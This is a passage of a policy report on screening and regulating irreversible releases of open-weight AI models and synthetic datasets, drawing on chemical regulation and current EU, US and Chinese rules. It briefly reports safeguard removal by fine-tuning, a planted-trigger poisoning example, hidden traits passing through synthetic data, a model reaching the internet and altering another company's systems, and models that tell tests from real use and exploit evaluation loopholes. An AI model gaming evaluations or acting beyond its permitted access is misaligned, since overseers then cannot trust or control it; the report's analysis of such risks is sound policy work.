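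Security teams want models they can adapt and run on their own machines. They may have details of an unpatched flaw that they cannot send to another company, or be responding to an attack that has cut them off from outside services. Attackers can use the same model, so whether its release helps defenders more than attackers depends on who can act on its findings faster. A large software company can patch its products in days, while a small hospital may take months.

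Open weights also let new companies compete without paying to train a large model from scratch. If only a few developers control the best models, they can set prices, withdraw features and decide which languages to support. Tse and colleagues count distributing this power more widely among the main benefits of openness, particularly for poorer countries. A government that already has the weights can keep running the model even if a dispute cuts off its access to a foreign host.

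Restrictions on publication also raise free expression problems. Requiring official permission to publish a file gives the state power over research and over tools for writing and making images. Officials could abuse that power or be slow to decide, and the public would struggle to judge a refusal if the evidence had to stay secret. Narrow rules about a few measurable capabilities would leave less room for abuse than a general power to refuse irreversible releases.

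Regulators cannot use the chemists' distinction between essential and non-essential uses to keep these benefits and avoid the harms. They can allow PFAS in medical devices and ban them in ski wax because different companies make those products and inspectors can check them. But when a developer publishes model weights for hospitals, everyone else can use them too. The developer could instead give private copies to selected hospitals, though those copies might leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

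### Who should have to prove what

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, makes the case for openness in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website. He accepts that open release is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restricting it. But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

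- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or website?

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would.

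In the meantime he would regulate whoever controls each decision. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product makers for what their software may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where governments set standards for cars, license drivers and hold bars responsible for serving drunk customers. He once favoured an agency that would approve software the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but now thinks a general-purpose model has too many uses for that.

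Buytaert says he favours open weights, and he co-founded Acquia, a company built around Drupal. More than 230 companies and organisations share his concern and signed a letter defending open weights after reports that American officials were considering limits on Chinese models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

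A demand for strong evidence can fail when companies do not have to gather it, as happened with PFAS. The EU's principle of "no data, no market" is meant to keep untested chemicals from being sold. According to Huppe, the auditors found it largely ineffective for PFAS, because most are not registered under REACH and manufacturers do not always have to test them. A government would have the same problem if it needed clear evidence to block a model but could not make developers look for any. Buytaert's standard can work only if developers have a duty to test, as he proposes, and the tests would have to include modified versions of their models.

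His question about whether blocking a release would help is harder to answer for models than for chemicals. Restricting one PFAS in the EU takes about five years on average, and manufacturers often then switch to a similar one that may be just as harmful. The proposal to restrict the whole class is partly meant to prevent this. A country could likewise set one limit for all open models above a certain capability, but it could not stop a developer abroad from publishing one, and files are much harder to stop at the border than chemicals.

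Toh and Jain would restrict the most capable models without waiting for proof that a particular one is catastrophic. They propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to everyone. More capable models for research and development might require users to register. Frontier models would stay on controlled servers, where approved organisations could use them under supervision.

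Regulators would assign a model's tier based on its capability, how independently it can act, the fields in which people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest result would set the tier, so a model with moderate abilities could be in the top tier if it can work for long periods without supervision or obtain resources for itself.

This would keep most models open and preserve a way to intervene where the potential harm is greatest. Toh and Jain would also give auditors and safety testers special access. That could replace some of the research benefits of publication, though researchers would need approval. Special access would do less for competition and local control, since a company or government using a frontier model would still depend on its host.

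"Frontier" is also hard to define. If the top tier covers only models close to the current best, a dangerous model will drop out of it when a better one arrives. A fixed limit avoids this, as it does with marginal risk, but it will eventually cover models that run on cheap hardware and that many developers can make.

### When waiting is worth it

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already open. Delay therefore keeps both choices available, a benefit economists call "option value". An invented example shows when this benefit matters.

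Suppose an open model would give the public 10 units of benefit a year for three years. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, which would cause 200 units of harm if the weights were public. Releasing it now would have an average net benefit of 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10 units, so a simple comparison of benefits and harms would favour release.

Now suppose that a year of testing would certainly reveal any flaw. The developer loses the first year's benefit and publishes only if the model is sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 units. Waiting is better, even though immediate release looked worthwhile. The next table shows results for different chances of a flaw and different qualities of testing.

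| Chance of a serious flaw | Share of flaws that a year of testing finds | Release now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10 | 18 |
| 2% | All | 26 | 19.6 |
| 10% | Half | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | None | 10 | 0 |

Delay is the worse choice in every row except the top one. If testing would find every flaw, delay is better only when the chance of a flaw is above about 5.6%. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, delay is better only when testing would find more than about 56% of flaws. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore be able to explain what it expects to learn and how.

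Option value supports a different policy from the P-sufficient approach. Cousins and colleagues worry about effects that nobody can predict, such as the damage to the ozone layer, which another year of laboratory tests in the 1930s would probably not have revealed. If tests cannot find the dangers that matter, waiting for their results only delays the same risk. The remaining reasons to hold back are that the possible harm is too great to risk at all, or that society can use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software or improving its defences against disease.

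Delaying a release can also remove options. Scientists now move on to newer models so quickly that a one-year delay could use up much of a model's useful life. A start-up that needed the weights may fail in the meantime, and customers may commit to a closed service that is hard to leave. If outside researchers would have found a flaw by studying the weights, the delay postpones its discovery.

The public loses less by waiting if the developer hosts the model before publishing its weights. In the example, suppose hosted access provides 6 of the 10 units of benefit in the first year, and the host can stop any harm quickly enough that it is negligible. With perfect testing and a 10% chance of a flaw, waiting is then worth 24 units, compared with 18 without hosting. When the chance is 2%, waiting with hosted access is worth 25.6 units, almost as much as the 26 from immediate release. Ordinary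 users can also expose faults that tests miss, as they did with GPT-4o within days. But they cannot show how the model would behave after someone changed its weights, so the developer would have to spend part of the year testing modified versions itself.

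## What rules and developers require before release today

A regulator can make a developer delay a release or test modified versions of a model only if the law gives it that power. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

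### What the EU asks of open models

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of developers' basic duties, which are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model. They also must not make money from it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. This exemption makes some sense, since outsiders can examine open weights. But it means that the EU requires less documentation for most of the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

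The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. Their developers can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025); GPAI means general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in another adequate way.

Before release, a developer who has signed must test the model for four kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. It must set measurable risk levels, add a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining that judgment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer must repeat the process before a significant update. The developer decides whether to release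 the model, whereas EPA decides on new chemicals.

The code of practice covers irreversibility mainly as a property of harm. Two of the six features it lists as contributing to a systemic risk are that the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse and that the risk grows with the model's reach. The code gives no unit or limit for either. Irreversible harm is different from being unable to recall a file, because a model could cause irreversible harm while its developer still controls every copy.

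How a developer releases a model matters more in the rules on safeguards. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", and the code suggests withholding the weights at first as one option. Safeguards added after training are usually easy to remove, so the developer of a dangerous open model would probably have to filter its training data as well.

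The code also requires developers to protect their weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that people can already download. This exception follows from marginal risk, because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But it is another way one release lowers the standard for others, since each powerful open release relaxes the duty to guard weaker closed models.

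### What a recall could mean

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, not for the models inside them. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A company that hosts its model can do this easily, as OpenAI did with the faulty update to GPT-4o.

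Returning a downloaded weights file achieves nothing, because the sender still has a copy that the developer cannot disable. The developer can delete the official page, ask hosting sites to remove other copies and tell business customers to stop using the model. Because a recall is defined by what a measure aims to achieve, a developer might comply with one while millions of people keep downloading the model elsewhere, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

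The developer's duty to monitor the model could also end at this point, just as the remaining copies become harder to track. Under the code of practice, monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market, which could mean the day its developer stops offering it.

### Who answers for a modified version

The EU code requires developers assessing a model's risks to consider its most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

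Someone who modifies another developer's model usually has no such duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects most fine-tunes to fall below this threshold.

The threshold is a poor guide to danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could spend 30 times that and still be exempt. Most of the cheap improvements in that research raised a model's test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Removing a model's safeguards can cost even less than these improvements.

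One practical reason for a high threshold is the number of organisations that modify models. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023, and no regulator could review all their work. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

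### The EU's 2026 amendments

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, mostly to give companies more time to prepare for rules on high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the changes do not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban could therefore apply to someone who makes a small fine-tune for sexual deepfakes, even if they fall below the one-third threshold.

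Under the preamble, safeguards should resist foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", which probably excludes much hostile fine-tuning. If people get round them anyway, the provider must take corrective action that is reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer who has lost control of the copies may therefore have to do less, which is fair because nobody can be expected to do the impossible. For irreversible chemical releases, by contrast, Cousins and colleagues conclude that more should be required before release.

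### The American review and its exemption

The United States has a voluntary federal review, which President Trump created by executive order in June 2026. Companies can give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for cybersecurity, but the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

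The administration finished the detailed framework in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that it was still unpublished in September, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on press accounts. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) cited people familiar with the matter who said the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

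The review therefore covers only models that a developer can still withdraw after release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why a decision to publish the weights should excuse a model from testing.

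MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and argues that a ban could work because people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or an American cloud company to run them. A ban would make a model harder to find and deter ordinary companies from using it, but it would not stop people from sharing the weights by torrent, as happened with LLaMA, or from running compressed models on their own computers.

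An earlier administration gave irreversibility more weight. In 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but advised the government to prepare to do so. NTIA reasoned that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open model, so restrictions work best before then. It wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match a new capability in closed ones. According to the House committee, open models in 2026 took about five months to match closed ones at building complete software exploits.

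California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers, whether their models are open or closed, to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state cannot use the law to block a release. New York's similar RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027.

### Chinese rules and guidance

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They focus on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and upholding users' rights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

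A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance that deals more directly with open models. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, say which uses they prohibit, and tell users about a model's risks and their own responsibilities. This could help careful users, but anyone who wants to misuse a model can ignore the prohibitions.

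Özcan and colleagues found that none of the places they surveyed had a common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt at such a standard. Z.AI publishes open models itself, so it has an interest in rules that keep open release possible. Tse and colleagues write that risk thresholds specific to open weights "have not yet been articulated", and propose setting them by considering four things together:

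- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to a faulty fine-tune.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced group could get the model to do after modifying it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. This is why Tse and colleagues want lower capability limits for open models. Suppose account checks and filters stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse a hosted model. With the same number of attempts, an open model with the same abilities would be successfully misused ten times as often. More people would probably try, since nobody could close their accounts.

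The framework's "red lines", the outcomes that developers must prevent, come from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. It does not specify how much lower the limits should be for open weights, and leaves that adjustment to "holistic judgment". Two careful developers could therefore test the same model, get the same scores and reach opposite decisions.

Resilience is an especially hard criterion to apply to a model that anyone can download. The model might be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders but not in one where none does, and publishing the weights makes it available in both. A cautious regulator would have to consider the least prepared places where the harm could start or spread.

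The assessment puts each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, if the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts it while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again |

A model belongs in the green zone only if its likely modified versions do too. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in the model's training, tools or form of release, so a developer that had hosted a model safely for a year would still have to reassess it before publishing the weights. The framework offers no way to recall a published model that later turns out to belong in the red zone. Hosting sites, other developers and the rest of society would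 have to limit the harm.

Z.AI's release of its model GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. The company said in August 2026 that the model could be used for harm as well as good. It first let security partners it had vetted test the model in controlled settings. It then gave more people access, including through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

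The case shows that a commercial developer of open models can delay publication and still release the weights. It is weaker evidence that the tests were good enough, because the account comes from Z.AI's own announcement and the framework does not report the partners' results or what would have made the company keep the weights private.

### A register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of advanced AI models. Its precedents include the registration of chemicals under REACH and American registers of drugs, medical devices and nuclear materials.

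Developers would register a model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the origin of its training data, whether its weights are open, and any test results. Governments could fine companies that failed to register, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register. That check could help a regulator find out which products depend on a model, which is difficult now.

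The register would require much less than REACH does. McKernon and colleagues want developers mainly to report information they already have, and they reject licensing and mandatory standards. A developer that had never tested a modified version could leave those results out, whereas REACH bars chemical companies from ignoring a warning sign.

A register that recorded each model's parent would be more useful for tracing variants than one that grouped models into families and kept full entries for only the most capable members. Developers could identify the parent model with little effort. Grouping would save paperwork, but the version that spreads furthest is often a smaller, compressed one, which might not get a full entry.

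### Synthetic data

None of these rules requires anyone to test a synthetic dataset before publishing it. The closest rules concern models already trained on such data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to disclose their use of synthetic data, according to *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026). The EU's training summary may also mention such use. Neither rule would apply to a research group that published only a file of generated questions and answers.

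Momha proposes a label for synthetic datasets, similar to a nutrition label on food. It would list the model that generated the data, along with the data's intended uses, known limitations, test results and version number. Identifying the model would be especially useful because hidden traits pass most easily when the model that generated the data and the model trained on it share the same base model. A developer could then avoid training on data from a model closely related to its own, or at least test for inherited flaws. The label would not help with the unlabelled text that developers collect from the web.

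### What nobody measures

The next table compares what the main programmes and proposals assess with the four properties that a PBT-style screen would need.

| | Persistence | Spread | Accumulation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No measure | Considers reach and user numbers, with no limit | No measure | Capability tests, including versions without safeguards |
| US federal review | No measure reported | No measure reported | No measure reported | Hacking ability, closed models only |
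| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Assumes that no open release can be reversed | Considers who could use the model, with no measure | Warns that flaws can spread, with no measure | Worst-case tests after modification |
| Proposed register | Records whether weights are open | Records how the developer monitors use | Records the origin of training data | Records existing test results |

Current rules and developer policies require or recommend tests only for harm, and developers set most of the thresholds themselves. The lack of a persistence test matters least, since nearly every open-weight release would get the same result. The lack of a test for accumulation is more serious. The code of practice requires developers to report whether they expect people to use their model to develop others, but not to test which flaws those other models would inherit.

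## A screening procedure, step by step

A regulator that wanted to test for persistence, spread, accumulation and harm would have to assemble its own screen. The one below, constructed for this report, follows the order of chemical regulation, from a dossier through simple indicators to fuller tests, and uses measurements from published AI research. All limits, prices and scores in the examples are invented. The screen would apply whenever people outside the developer receive a file, even a restricted group like the one that first received LLaMA.

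### The dossier

Before release, the developer would send the regulator a dossier with these entries.

| Entry | What reviewers use it for |
|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) | Checking that the developer releases the same file that it tested |
| Every parent model, teacher model and dataset, with version numbers | Finding related artifacts that someone has already tested |
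| What the developer changed, and how much computing power it used | Deciding whether the parents' results still apply |
| Who will receive the file, where, and under what licence | Estimating recall time and spread |
| The smallest machine that can run it after compression | Estimating spread |
| Intended uses, and any dangerous subjects in the training data | Choosing harm tests |
| Every safety test so far, including bad results, and the attacker each test assumed | Judging harm |

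The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would already collect several of these entries. The emphasis on parent and teacher models comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which calls for developers to disclose a model's origins ahead of its benchmark scores. Without that information, people who build on a model cannot tell which earlier model its flaws came from.

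Many developers would struggle to complete the dossier today. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 376 included safety-specific information, and popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, only 14% of which disclosed their training datasets.

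A blank entry should therefore count against the developer. If a dossier names no parent, reviewers could run a lineage test on the weights. If the test didn't identify a parent, they could assume the most capable plausible one. Similarly, REACH lets chemical companies either test a suspect substance or handle it as if it were persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic.

### A first tier that clears most artifacts

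Reviewers would begin with three questions:

1. Does a copy of the model with its refusals removed score above a set mark on cheap tests of dangerous knowledge and skills?
2. Did the developer make the artifact for a listed harm, such as sexual images of real people, or train it on material for one?
3. Does the artifact descend from, or learn from, another that failed the screen or never went through it?

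If all three answers were no, the developer could release the artifact at once. Any yes or "unknown" would send it to the second tier.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests because a model's clear failure can rule out a serious risk. It gives the example of three computer security tests. In the cheapest, HonestCyberEval, the tester shows the model which lines of code are faulty. A model that cannot exploit a flaw even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. Success is only a weak sign of danger, so a regulator would follow it with BountyBench, which is closer to the work of real security experts, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

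Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models, and would give lighter checks to models well behind them. The first question uses a fixed threshold instead, so that a dangerous model still gets full testing when better ones appear.

The first tier would raise many false alarms, mainly because dangerous releases are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 releases are dangerous, and that the first tier flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 90 dangerous releases and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged releases would be dangerous. A regulator that blocked every flagged release would block more than five harmless ones for each dangerous one.

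A second tier with the same accuracy would reduce the 585 flagged releases to about 106, of which 81 would be dangerous. If the first tier cost $500 per release and the second $50,000, the programme would cost about $34 million, compared with $500 million for running the second tier on everything. But the two tiers together would miss 19 dangerous releases, while the second tier alone would miss 10.

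Since nobody can recall a released file, it would make sense to set the first tier to flag more releases. With 99% sensitivity and 85% specificity, it would send 1,584 releases to the second tier. The two tiers would then miss about 11 dangerous releases, and the programme would cost $84 million. These figures hold only if the tiers' mistakes are unrelated. If both tiers miss the same kind of danger, the second adds little protection.

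The share of releases that are dangerous depends on the harm. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 language models without safeguards on Hugging Face, which hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024. That is about 1.7%, but the count includes general-purpose models that never had safeguards, and many of them may add no marginal risk. Models that could help cause a catastrophe are presumably much rarer. If 10,000 releases included one such model, the original first tier would probably flag it, along with about 500 harmless ones.

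### The second tier

Artifacts that reached the second tier would go through four tests.

| Property | Quantity measured | Standard conditions | Existing tool | Is there a defensible cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Recall time: how long the developer needs to end all outside access | The developer uses all its powers and the main hosting sites cooperate | None needed; reviewers read the release plan | Yes, but nearly every downloadable file fails |
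| Spread | Memory of the cheapest machine that runs the artifact | The most compressed version that keeps 90% of the original's harm score | Ordinary compression software | No; any limit would be a convention |
| Accumulation | Transfer ratio, and the rise in the trait in each student | A student with the teacher's base and two other popular models, trained on text and, where available, full probabilities | Published experiments, but no standard kit | No |
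| Harm | How much a modified copy helps a specified user, compared with public tools on a fixed date | Experts modify the model with budgets of $500 and $1 million; novices use it, with relevant documents to hand | TamperBench for some modifications, plus separate tests for each harm | Partly; reviewers can measure the increase, but how much to allow is a policy choice |

Reviewers would need a separate result for harmful requests on each subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject explained 36% of the variation in compliance, while the choice of model explained only 15%. An average across subjects would make these models look moderately safe on all of them.

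Breivik and colleagues set their cut-offs at the lowest values among 14 known pollutants, and an AI regulator could use the same method. It could score a few dozen models that people have used to make sexual deepfakes and set the limit at the lowest score. This limit would catch every model in the set, though perhaps many harmless ones too. No comparable set exists for mass-casualty attacks, so experts would have to set that limit by judgment.

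### From test results to a decision

In the hypothetical examples, reviewers measure harm by the percentage of steps in a dangerous procedure that a novice can complete. Novices complete 40% with the tools that were public on the reference date. The regulator sets a limit of 50% for models with public weights and 65% for models that a developer hosts under supervision. It allows a trait to rise by less than ten percentage points in any standard student.

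| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The artifact clears the first tier, or all its second-tier results are within the limits even at the top of their error ranges | Release |
| The harm estimate is within the public limit, but its error range extends past it | Staged release: host the model, test it further, then decide about the weights |
| The harm estimate is over the public limit, but the top of its range is within the hosted limit | Gated access: approved users reach the model on the developer's servers |
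| The top of the harm range is over the hosted limit, a trait rises too much in a student, the artifact serves a listed harm, or the developer refuses to test it | Hold, until the developer fixes the problem if it can |

The procedure accounts for persistence by setting a lower limit for public weights and by using the top of the error range. A file that nobody could recall would still pass if it was harmless enough. Spread has no separate row, but if a model could run on a laptop, that would be a reason to test it with more kinds of user.

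Three invented artifacts show how the table works.

| | Near-frontier model | Small fine-tune | Synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 200 billion weights, from a large company | An 8-billion-weight model from 2024, which a two-person firm trained on 3,000 veterinary notes | 60,000 questions and answers on school science |
| First tier | Scores 71% without refusals; the mark is 50% | Scores 31% without refusals; parent already screened | Harmless text, but nobody has screened the teacher |
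| Persistence | No recall possible | Test not needed | No recall possible |
| Spread | 100 gigabytes when compressed | Test not needed | Fits on any laptop |
| Accumulation | Flattery rises 6 points in a student | Test not needed | Unsafe answers rise 12 points in one student |
| Harm | 48%, give or take 4 points | Test not needed | No dangerous instructions |
| Decision | Staged release | Release | Hold until repaired |

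Novices completed 41% of the steps with the near-frontier model as released, because it refused most of their requests. They completed 44% with the $500 modification and 48% with the $1 million one. The 48% estimate is within the public limit of 50%, but its error range extends to 52%, so the company hosts the model while reviewers run a larger trial. Reducing the margin of error from 4 points to 1.5 takes about seven times as many trials. If the estimate stays at 48%, the top of the range falls to 49.5% and the company can publish the weights.

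The company also found that the finished model flattered users in 26% of answers, up from 14% before the last stage of training. A student with the same base, trained on the finished model's answers, flattered them in 20%, compared with 14% for a control student. The transfer ratio is (20 − 14)/(26 − 14), or 0.5. The 6-point rise is within the limit, but the company should mention it in the model card.

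The dataset's teacher gives unsafe answers to 29% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for its unaltered version. The student that shares the teacher's base model reaches 17%, compared with 5% for its control, so the transfer ratio is again 0.5. Two unrelated students hardly change, so a regulator that had tested only those would have approved the dataset. The publisher can fix the problem cheaply by regenerating the answers with a teacher that has passed the screen.

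The decision on the veterinary model could easily be a false negative. Suppose the contractor who supplied the notes had planted 250 that teach the model to recommend a dangerous dose whenever a certain phrase appears. Bengio and colleagues report that 250 malicious documents can be enough. A reviewer who read 100 of the notes at random would see about eight planted ones, but might not recognise them, since each would look like an ordinary note with an odd phrase in it. The second tier would probably miss the problem too.

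A false positive is more likely when the first tier tests knowledge but the harm requires practical help. A university's chemistry tutoring model might score 58% on the first-tier test because it has learned its textbooks well. In the second tier, novices using a modified copy of the model complete 40% of the steps, the same share as novices using public tools. The university can then release the model, but only after a $50,000 test and perhaps months of delay.

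### Judging variants in groups

Nobody could test every variant separately. Lin and colleagues estimate that just installing a language model takes at least ten minutes. Installing all 700,000 on Hugging Face, one after another, would have taken more than 13 years.

New variants also appear quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until someone published a tool that automated the removal, and about 338 a month afterwards.

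Chemical regulators assess large families of chemicals with read-across, which infers a chemical's properties from similar chemicals that have been tested. Lin and colleagues did something similar with AI models. They built a graph connecting 17,104 models to their parents and training data. They then used 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and 171 labelled datasets to train a program to infer which other models lacked them. They checked 84 of the flagged models at random, and all 84 lacked safeguards. This suggests that false alarms were rare, probably under 4%, but it does not show how many models without safeguards the program missed.

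ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) sets stricter conditions. Besides showing that the substances have similar structures, the company must explain why the similarity allows a prediction, account for their differences, and make the case separately for each property. It can also take a worst-case approach, using the result from a tested substance that should have a stronger effect than the untested one.

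The worst-case approach suits model families well. If experts with $1 million could not make a parent model dangerous, someone who spends $200 training it on legal letters is unlikely to do so. The parent's worst result then serves as an upper limit for many of its descendants, though some kinds of changes make that limit unreliable.

| Change to a tested parent | What reviewers can infer | What they should test again |
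|---|---|---|
| Compression | The parent's worst harm score is probably an upper limit | Refusals |
| Short fine-tune on an unrelated subject | The same | Refusals and other safety behaviour |
| Training on a dangerous subject, or adding new tools | Very little | Harm |
| Merging with another model | Very little | Harm, and known flaws of both parents |
| Distillation into a new model | Nothing from the weights | Harm and inherited traits |

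Casper and colleagues list compression, merging and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety, so even a compressed copy needs a quick check that it still refuses harmful requests. A merged model is especially hard to judge from tests of its parent models. If one parent is good at finding software flaws and the other at carrying out long tasks, neither parent's results would show what the merged model could do.

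Small changes also add up. Toh and Jain warn that with each generation of derivatives, the model people use drifts further from the one the developer tested. A regulator could limit this drift by adding up the modification spending along each line of descent. If the parent's test covered $1 million of modification, a chain of $150,000 fine-tunes would exceed that at the seventh, and that model would need its own test. Cost is a crude measure, though, because a few hundred well-chosen examples can change a model more than a large amount of ordinary text.

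The third edition of the OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals* describes ways to measure how well read-across performs and how uncertain its results are. Reviewers could hide the results of 50 tested AI model variants, predict them from related models and publish the errors. The largest errors would matter more than the average, since a single badly misjudged variant could be dangerous.

### Cost, gaming and dishonest dossiers

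Small developers would find even a modest screen burdensome. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, say that regulators should weigh the burden of a test against the developer's size and capacity, as well as how it plans to release the model. Read-across reduces this burden because the company that made the parent model pays for the expensive tests, and the makers of ordinary fine-tunes rely on its results. But a small developer's files can be just as dangerous as a large one's, so a public laboratory that tests small developers' models free or at low cost would be better than exempting those developers from the second tier.

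Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can impose burdens that outweigh their benefits. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. This argument is less convincing for hobbyists who download a compressed model with one click. The dossier depends less on such readers because its main users would be the regulator's staff.

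Developers could also train a model to do well on the tests. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Reviewers could keep some test questions secret and choose the modifications at random after the developer had submitted the file's fingerprint. They would also need the weights themselves, so that they could modify the model instead of relying on its answers. Even then, they might not try the right modification. Casper and colleagues say testing every possible attack would take too much computing power, and researchers do not yet know which attacks they can safely leave out.

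Companies that write their own dossiers have a reason to leave out bad results, and voluntary promises have not solved this. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Reviewers can check some entries directly, for instance by comparing the model's weights with those of its declared parent model. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic "proof of training", which could let a developer show that it followed a stated training process without revealing the data.

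The regulator would need audits and penalties for entries that are harder for reviewers to check. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by hiding a bad result, and the regulator thoroughly audits 5% of dossiers. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. McKernon and colleagues propose fines based on a company's annual turnover. Such a fine might reach that level for a large company, but not for a two-person firm. For small firms, the regulator would do better to audit more often or check the riskiest entries before release.

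### Foreign releases and leaks

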